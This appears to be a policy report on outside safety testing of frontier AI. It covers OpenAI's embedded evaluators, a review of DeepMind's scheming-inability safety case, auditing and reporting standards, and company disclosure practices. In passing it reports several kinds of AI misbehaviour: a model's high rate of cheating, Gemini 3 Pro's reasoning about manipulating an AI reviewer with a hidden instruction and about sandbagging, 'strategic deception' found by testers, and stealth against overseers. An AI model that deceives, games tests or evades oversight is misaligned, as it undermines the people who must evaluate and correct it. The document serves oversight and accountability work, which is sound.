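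OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They include Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that investigates how models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
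| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Covers one training run; a planned second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal states during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

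Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its plan for METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, internal tests and many past transcripts, which outside evaluators have rarely seen.

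The access is still far from an employee's, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls it "not comparable". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which HeadTopics reposted, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem privately.

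A more basic objection, from thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the purpose Amodei gave for embedding evaluators. Thezvi still welcomed the programme and approved of all four assessors, though he thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for slightly better access and asking colleagues why there were negotiations at all after that pledge.

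OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but Altman did not include that qualification in his promise.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with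 staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open.

Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. The complaint is still serious because one of Apollo's four questions is whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their overseers. A single bad example from any stage of training would be enough to answer yes, but to answer no, Apollo would have to examine every stage that could have created such an incentive. Access to only one stage would not be enough to rule out a problem. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo won't be able to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

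Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A similar list from Apollo would settle much of the dispute.

### Review before publication

Companies have good reasons to read an outside report before it is published. A description of how to bypass a safeguard helps attackers until the company fixes the weakness, and training details are valuable to competitors. Testers also make mistakes that the company may be best placed to spot. When outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the analysis from those agents was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

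The argument against company review is that a company could also use it to call an embarrassing finding confidential, or to argue over the wording until the launch has passed. The company may not even need to do either, because a tester that wants to examine its next model has a reason to avoid a dispute over this one.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed at the top. OpenAI approved the post even though it reported Sol's unusually high rate of cheating, so the company did not block all bad news. But readers see only the posts that a company has approved, so they can't know whether METR left something out to get approval, or whether OpenAI would have approved a worse finding.

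Apollo negotiated clearer rules for its pilot. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

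Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is harder to defend. It guards against rumour and misunderstanding, but an employee may be the only source for some facts, such as a warning that a manager dismissed in a meeting. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the employee said.

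Someone also has to decide whether a requested redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will send the unredacted report to the committee, which it describes as independent but which is still part of the organisation under examination.

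The Financial Express columnist proposes a better division of powers. Companies could correct errors, supply further evidence and point out security risks, while evaluators would control their own technical conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to leave out of the public version, which would still include the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. This would meet the companies' legitimate concerns without giving them a veto, though they would have to trust another outsider with confidential information.

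### An outside review of Google's safety case

If a company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can examine it without access to the model. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

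The review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Most of the paper's authors belonged to a governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact. Google clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments. They set out each step of Google's argument, looked for doubts that could defeat it, worked out for themselves how harm could occur, and built counterarguments. They examined the evidence Google had published but did not repeat its tests.

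In Google's argument, let *H* mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, *S* that it is as capable of stealth as the most skilled humans, and *A* that it has enough situational awareness.

1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
3. Therefore the model lacks *H*.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness support only premise 2. Premise 1 rests on threat modelling and other researchers' published work. If premise 1 is false, a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

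Barrett and colleagues directed much of their criticism at Google's argument that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. They found that Google supported this argument with a short analogy and no worked examples, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change passed through ordinary controls without any stealth.

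The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers had set as their own financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, while Google's claim concerns a model that acts on purpose and may have to hide its actions. Still, a model that needs to get only one harmful change past a reviewer probably needs much less stealth than one that must deceive its overseers for months, which is enough to put premise 1 in doubt.

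The reviewers also found the scope of the safety case unclear. Google did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included tools and memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google has commercial reasons to improve, but Google did not explain what would make the argument no longer valid. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research.

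The reviewers concluded that these concerns materially affect the scope of the safety case and its usefulness for decisions. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Some of the gaps may exist only in what Google published, since the reviewers never saw any internal risk analysis Google had. They also praised Google for stating its argument unusually clearly and for releasing the tests they needed for the review.

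### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to distinguish a three-week test through an ordinary interface from an inspection of a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues set this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything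 important.

OpenAI's pilot shows why a single scale is difficult to apply. Apollo and Transluce get more non-public information than most earlier testers did, which is a step towards AAL-2. But neither will assess how OpenAI governs itself, secures its models or makes safety decisions as a whole, all of which a company-wide audit would have to cover. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 should come somewhat closer to such an audit, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect its release decisions.

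Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, an auditor assessing a Gemini model might assume that Google had not given the model new tools. If Google later added tools, the finding would lapse until an auditor had checked the change, even if Google's own framework did not require a new full assessment.

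To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the United States supervises the accountants who audit public companies.

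Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from such a system. This is a reason to want the supervisory body, because without it the auditors would largely set their own standards. The paper does not settle how auditors should be paid, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the company under audit. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but forgoing payment would be much harder for an auditor that had to monitor a developer all year.

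## Writing up a test and choosing what to withhold

Few people will test a frontier model before its release or inspect a developer's records. Everyone else has to judge a test from what the developer writes about it, and they can learn little from a score alone.

The format of a test can change how two models compare. In OpenAI's report on o3, that model and an earlier one, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 looked no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models may have hit the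 ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI named the format it used, but few readers could have known how it affected the result.

### Three reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, they wrote 28 criteria covering the threat, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison and how the results are interpreted. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28.

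Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and meeting its fuller version earns one point. For example, a developer earns half a point for giving a margin of error and a full point for also stating how many times it ran the test. Only information in the report counts. A developer that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper, because readers should find the evidence in one place. The grade measures only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

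Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reports on 23 criteria. At least one report at least partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. No developer gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation or the evidence that would have led it to a different conclusion. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google 5 of 19 for its own.

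Each company could have improved its report by copying the others. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a model that had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

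The grades involve some judgement, and three reports are a small sample. But Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

STREAM includes little about who carried out a test and on what terms, which is the focus of *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends that each report state who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. This information can go in a separate document, called an audit card, or in an existing safety report.

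Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had examined (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). Only three gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about the people who had provided human baselines. None stated what change to the model would make the findings out of date. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed template. The scheme rewards candour even about weak practice, so a developer can get full marks for review by admitting that nobody reviewed the test and explaining why.

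Both standards require somebody to read each report and fill in a form. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work with software that collects published benchmark results. Without assigning grades, the software flags whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether the score is comparable with others. It shows researchers which settings are missing and gives policymakers a plain statement such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

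By June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. About 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, or the maximum output length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% cut-off doesn't account for sampling error.

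Most of these results come from public benchmarks of general ability, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers report tests for weapons or deception. Software can detect a missing setting much more easily than it can judge how well a test represents the threat. People assessing a safety report still have to make that judgment themselves.

### A checklist for a single result

The three standards overlap, and a reader who wants to check one result can combine them into ten items.

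| Item | What the developer should state | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which checkpoint it tested, how that differs from the released model, and which safeguards were on | STREAM |
| Threat | Which route to harm the test stands for, and why | STREAM |
| Sample | A representative task and answer, without the dangerous parts | STREAM |
| Attempts | How many tasks and attempts there were, and what counts as success | STREAM |
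| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, agent software, and limits on time and output | STREAM, Evaluation Cards |
| Result | Typical and best performance, with a margin of error | STREAM |
| Human baseline | Who took the same test, under what conditions, and how they scored | STREAM |
| Deciding score | What result would have changed the verdict, and whether the developer settled this beforehand | STREAM |
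| People | Who ran the test, on what terms and with what access, and who reviewed it | Audit cards |
| Faults and doubts | Errors, shortcuts and disagreements, and how staff handled them | STREAM, audit cards |

A developer that chooses the deciding score after seeing the results can always set it just above them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to register that score in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. In their invented example, a company tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

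Companies can reasonably object that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would raise concern. A company could still depart from that set, but readers would see that it had and could ask why.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements among their staff and how long the safety team had to study the results before launch. A finding that three of eight team members disputed is weaker than a unanimous one, but both may be stronger than a finding the team had no time to dispute.

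### Grading two entries in the Gemini 3 Pro report

The table below applies the checklist to what Google DeepMind reported about Gemini 3 Pro on cyber attacks and misalignment. It uses STREAM's grades (1, ½ and 0) but is more lenient, giving half a point for any substantial part of the information. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas.

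| Item | Cyber attacks | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Version | ½: final version on the 12 older hard challenges; safeguards not stated | ½: a "similar earlier version"; safeguards not stated |
| Threat | 1: links the tests to the cost of real attacks | 1: names sabotage of code, research and decisions |
| Sample | 0: describes kinds of task but shows none | ½: outlines two tasks and quotes the model's reasoning |
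| Attempts | ½: 75 per older challenge; no figure for the 13 new ones | ½: 50 per challenge; inconsistent number of stealth tests |
| Elicitation | ½: lists tools and retries; no prompts or step limit for this model | ½: one sentence on the agent software |
| Result | ½: number of challenges solved, but not how often | ½: a score for each challenge, but no rule for counting it as solved |
| Human baseline | 0: calls the challenges professional level but gives no human scores | 0: no human scores |
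| Deciding score | 0: alert threshold met, but no number given | 0: no number; Google calls the tests exploratory |
| People | ½: describes the outside testers' work but doesn't name them | ½: the same |
| Faults and doubts | 1: discloses two shortcuts and changes to the tools | 1: quotes signs that the model recognised a test |
| **Total** | **4½ out of 10** | **5 out of 10** |

The totals are rough, and another grader could easily score either one a point higher or lower. Every item also counts equally, though a missing deciding score is a more serious omission than a missing step limit.

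Google was most open about what could have gone wrong. It disclosed the two shortcuts described earlier and said they had made the challenges only slightly easier. It also reported how many attempts each Gemini model had, which shows that the models were not tested on equal terms.

In the misalignment entry, the excerpts from the model's reasoning are more informative than the scores. In one stealth test, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the reviewer was another language model that it could manipulate with a hidden instruction. In another, its reasoning included the option of sandbagging by dropping a secret goal it had been told to pursue, then rejected it. Google reported finding no examples of sandbagging. The excerpts show readers some of the evidence for that judgement, though Google chose which ones to publish.

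The cyber verdict is hard to check because Google didn't give a number for the alert threshold. Google says in one passage that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet the threshold, after two Gemini 2.5 models had met it under the earlier framework. But its chart caption links crossing the threshold to the rise from 6 to 11 hard challenges solved, as if 6 had not been enough. Google may have changed the threshold when it updated its framework, or it may have worded the caption loosely, and a number would have settled which. Google also didn't say how many of the 13 new challenges a model would have to solve to reach the critical level. The verdict was easy to accept when the score was zero, but readers can't tell whether two or three successes would change it.

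Google says it has set no explicit criteria for accepting risk in its misalignment tests, because the method is new. That is a fair reason for not having a fixed pass mark. But Google still reported that the model had reached neither of its critical levels, so it must have had some idea of what result would be worrying.

Google ran the misalignment tests on an earlier version of the model and expected the final version to perform similarly, because general capability tests had shown no material change. Disclosing this was good practice, but the argument is weak. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than the Gemini 2.5 models in several areas, yet scored much lower on a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern, so general ability doesn't reliably predict stealth scores. Google ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version and could have rerun at least the stealth tests as well.

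The number of stealth tests also changes within the report. Google mentions five stealth tests from an earlier research paper when it describes its threat modelling, but in the methods section it mentions only four from that paper and says the model solved one of them. If Google left a test out, readers don't know why, or how the model did on it, so the true result could be one of five or two of five. If "five" is a mistake, a second reader with a checklist would probably have caught it.

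Neither entry includes scores from people who took the same tests. This omission matters most for misalignment, because Google argues that a model would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth before it could cause severe harm. Without human scores, readers can't tell how far Gemini 3 Pro is from that level. In the same report, Google compares the model's scores on AI research tasks with human results, so it knew such comparisons are useful.

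Google didn't name any of the outside groups that tested the model for either entry, and its term "evaluator(s)" leaves unclear whether there was one group or several. It has since named two testers for Gemini 3. The outside testers also worked on an earlier version of the model. On misalignment, they found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google responded that this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was too poor at stealth and situational awareness. It didn't say how often the deception happened or describe the circumstances, so readers can't judge what "substantial" and "limited" mean here.

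### Reasons to withhold information

Some of these gaps may be deliberate, and a developer can have good reasons for them. The strongest is security, because publication is irreversible. A set of questions about making a pathogen, published with answers, would be a partial manual for making one. A detailed account of how testers got past a filter would help others do the same. Even a good prompt can be sensitive, since an attacker could use it to get more out of the model. But security doesn't justify withholding details that an attacker couldn't use, such as the number of attempts or the size of a human control group.

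Developers also have to keep their test questions out of training data. If the questions and answers appear online, later models may learn them, and a high score will no longer show that a model can solve new problems. Replacing a good question set is expensive and slow. This is a strong argument against publishing a whole test, but a much weaker one against publishing a single question, especially once the developer has stopped using the test. Google had retired several of its cyber evaluations by November 2025 and could have taken its examples from those, after removing anything dangerous.

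The third reason is commercial. The software that turns a model into a capable agent may also be part of a product, and rivals would like to know how it works. Outsiders also have some interest in protecting such secrets, because a company that had to publish its best elicitation methods might use weaker ones in its safety tests and so underestimate the danger. But this is the easiest of the three reasons to abuse, since almost anything a company does could be useful to a competitor.

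None of these reasons justifies withholding the alert threshold. Publishing it would not help an attacker or reveal test questions, and it would give rivals little information they could sell. The staff who train the developer's models can already know the number, so withholding it would not prevent them from training a model to score just below it.

Whether to name the testers is a harder question, because some may want privacy and a government body may not want to advertise which models it is examining. Staufer and colleagues suggest describing testers' backgrounds anonymously and as a group where privacy is a concern. Google could have done that and stated what access the testers had, without naming anyone.

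Other omissions are probably unintentional. Staff often write these reports under pressure from a launch date, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing items may be oversights. Readers can't tell an oversight from a secret or an embarrassment unless the developer says that it has left something out.

### Alternatives to leaving it out

The simplest alternative is to remove only the sensitive words. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI did this with test questions in a 2024 study of biological threats. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps. The reader still learns enough to tell a demanding practical task from a quiz about facts: the question requires a detailed protocol, the answer has four steps and takes up about 600 words, and the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test.

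Summaries are safer but leave out more information. A developer that can't describe its test scenarios can still report how many there were, how often the model succeeded and what kind of help it gave. Google's summary of the deception findings is less informative because it uses adjectives and gives no figures.

A developer can give details that have to stay secret, such as the full elicitation method, to a government institute or another independent body. STREAM deducts no points for the omission if the developer says so in the report and the outside body provides a statement about the withheld material. Ideally, the outside body would say in that statement whether the testers followed good practice. A statement from a government institute that the elicitation was thorough would be evidence of its quality, while a developer's statement that it shared its methods shows only that the institute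 received them. Readers would then depend on the institute's competence and independence.

A developer can also register the deciding score with a third party before testing and publish it with the result. This would keep the score secret during testing and prevent the developer from changing it afterwards.

A redaction log would help readers see how much a developer had withheld, and why. For each omission, the developer would record the type of information, the reason for withholding it, who approved the decision, who had seen the full version, and when that reason would no longer apply. An entry might read: "Prompt for cyber agent, about two pages. Commercial secret. Approved by the head of safety. Seen in full by a government institute. Review when we retire the agent." The log would have to describe some omissions vaguely, since a precise description could itself reveal sensitive information.

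Such a log takes little effort if staff keep it while they write. Readers could use it to see whether a redaction affects the main finding and whether the developer redacts too much, for example if most entries cite commercial secrecy and few cite security. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and developers could do the same in their own reports. Redacting a pathogen's name rarely changes what readers should believe about a model, but redacting a success rate often does, so a developer that withholds a rate should state how much less certain readers should be.

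## How companies differ in what they publish and when

Companies decide which models to publish safety reports for, how much each report covers, whether to redact parts of it, and whether to release it before or after people start using the model.

### Five recent flagship models

The table compares one flagship model from each of five American companies. Most details come from the companies' own documents, such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which links to that model's system card. Those on Meta come mainly from Samadi, who studied eight release documents from four companies.

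| Company and model | Main safety document | When it appeared | Risks covered include | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Safety & Security Report (217 pages) | 13 days after a restricted release | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | External tests in each misuse domain |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | System card | Within six days of release | Cyber, deception and other misconduct | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
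| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | System card | Same day | Chemical and biological weapons, prompt injection, misconduct | Frontier Design, METR |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | By June 2026, for an April release | Chemical and biological weapons, harmful content, model behaviour | Includes external evaluations |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | System card | Dated 7 April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Unnamed testers for Grok 4, an earlier model |

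A table like this goes out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, three of them Google's, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Few people would read a 217-page report on each, so it matters a lot which new models a company treats as versions of ones it has already assessed, and whether it tells readers.

Chinese developers offer much less to compare. The Future of Life Institute checked 2025 models from these companies and found outside safety testing only at Z.ai. Missing information matters more when a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, because the company can't withdraw the model or add filters to copies that other people run.

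Anthropic published its card on the day of release, while Google published its report 13 days after giving Argon to trusted cyber defenders. The public, however, got Google's report and the model at roughly the same time. Google was still changing the guardrails during those 13 days, so a report on the first day would have described unfinished safeguards. That is a fair reason to delay the results on safeguards, but a weaker one to delay the results on what the model can do without them, which early users with the less restricted version most needed.

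Length is a poor measure of a chapter's quality. In Google DeepMind's Argon report, the chapter on harmful manipulation takes up about 15 pages and the one on cyber attacks about 7. Yet Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching its critical level for cyber, and the report's summary contains no such warning about manipulation. A chapter's quality depends on whether it includes the number of attempts, the tools and the score that would have changed the verdict.

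Samadi argues that a very detailed report can make readers confident before they understand its limits. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages, but its most useful reasoning is short. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its CBRN threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter protections. In the Muse Spark report, Meta similarly distinguished between the model and the product. It judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached a high-risk category before safeguards, and that the risk remaining after safeguards was acceptable.

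### Google's record, from a missing card to 217 pages

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as the company's most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card was still missing on 9 April. Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on its most powerful public models.

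A Google spokesperson told the journalists that the company had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google had first given that answer a week earlier. Google did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although the British institute had received earlier generations of Gemini.

Google's explanation may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could check it while people were already using the model. By May, Google had published a model card for the preview version but was still putting off the fuller technical report. Waiting makes sense if a preview goes to a few testers, but much less if it is open to the public, who are exposed to the model's faults whether or not the release is called a preview.

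Other companies had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the tool, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market before looking into its safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted lawmakers to set transparency requirements that companies couldn't evade.

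For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google added a short framework report and a supplement on its methods to the model card. In the supplement, Google disclosed that some comparison scores for rival models came from those models' developers. Samadi thinks such a set of documents can be clearer than one long report if readers can easily see how to navigate it. But when the short card circulates alone, readers see the conclusion that the model reached no critical level without the definitions and tests behind it.

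Google DeepMind said on its frontier safety page that the safety reports listed there contained the "full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans." In late July 2026, the only report listed was for Gemini 3 Pro, so it was unclear which report, if any, covered the newer Gemini 3.5. Google did write model cards for some later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns model cards into trading cards for comparison. But Google describes its model cards as summaries.

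Google's framework doesn't require a full assessment of every later version, so Google may have checked the newer models and found nothing that required one. It may also have assessed them in full and not published the results. Readers couldn't tell which, but Google could have clarified this by adding one line per model to the same page.

Google published its 217-page report on Argon less than three months later. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google said it was reporting more because models were advancing quickly and managing their risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". He welcomed the report's length. But Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, and he accused it of doing so to make Argon always come out ahead. He thought this was clearest in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what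 they want to hear. Google could have avoided the suspicion by comparing Argon with the same earlier model throughout, or with both.

In about a year and a half, Google went from publishing no report at launch to publishing its longest one. This is progress, but one long report doesn't establish a practice, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models the following month.

### What Google promises to disclose

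Google made no commitment in its framework to publish anything like the Argon report. In the section on disclosures in version 3.1, Google DeepMind says only that "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" in certain cases. Several conditions have to hold:

- Google has judged that a model has reached a critical level.
- The model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".
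- Sharing the information would make frontier AI safer.

If all the conditions hold, the information Google shares may include the model's characteristics, test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google sets no deadline for sharing it. The company says it may also consider informing other outside organisations.

The word "unmitigated" excludes many cases from the promise. If a future Gemini model could help a small group carry out a biological attack, the promise would not apply once Google judged that its filters had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Governments might still want to know about the model and examine the filters themselves. Argon also falls outside the promise, because Google found only that it might be approaching critical levels. Google could return to short reports, or publish none, without breaking this part of its framework,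 though other pledges and new laws may require more.

Security is a good reason to tell governments more than the public, but not to withhold the basic facts. Google could promise to publish, within a fixed number of days, which thresholds it assessed and what it concluded about each, and share the sensitive evidence only with governments.

### Restrictions on what staff can say

If a company's report leaves something out, its employees are often the only people who know. In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had contracts forbidding them to criticise the company publicly. One contract the newspaper saw kept the ban in place after the employee left, with no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Two current employees said such clauses made it harder to tell the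 public about the possible consequences of AI. One said that dozens of colleagues had recently discussed the contracts on an internal platform.

Google replied that it doesn't enforce such restrictions against former employees, and that it has removed the part covering them from contracts for new staff. It also said it encourages open discussion of safety and has internal channels for raising concerns. The employees want the change to cover existing contracts too.

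They have a strong case, because a clause against criticism, unlike a duty of confidentiality, can stop someone from commenting on information that is already public. A former tester who thought the Argon report made a result sound better than it was might hesitate to say so, even if doing so revealed no secret. An assurance that Google won't enforce the clause offers less protection than deleting it, since Google could change its mind. Spider's Web points out that staff can be wrong or not know all the facts, but outsiders need to hear an objection to judge whether it is mistaken.

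Other criticism of Google DeepMind that autumn was mainly about military contracts, which two researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, gave as their reason for resigning. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*. She also said colleagues feared retaliation. Google said it has dedicated reporting channels and strict policies against retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

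In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, would leave Google DeepMind in September for the part of Google responsible for public policy and government relations. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

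Moving outside the laboratory that builds the models gives the team more distance from the people who want to launch them. But the team may hear about new models later, and its new colleagues have their own reasons to want a reassuring report. The Argon report came out the month after the move and included several warnings, so there is no obvious sign that the team's findings have become milder.

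### How researchers score the companies

Several groups have tried to compare companies systematically. Their rankings conflict in places, largely because they score different things.

| Study | What it scores | Who gives the scores | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
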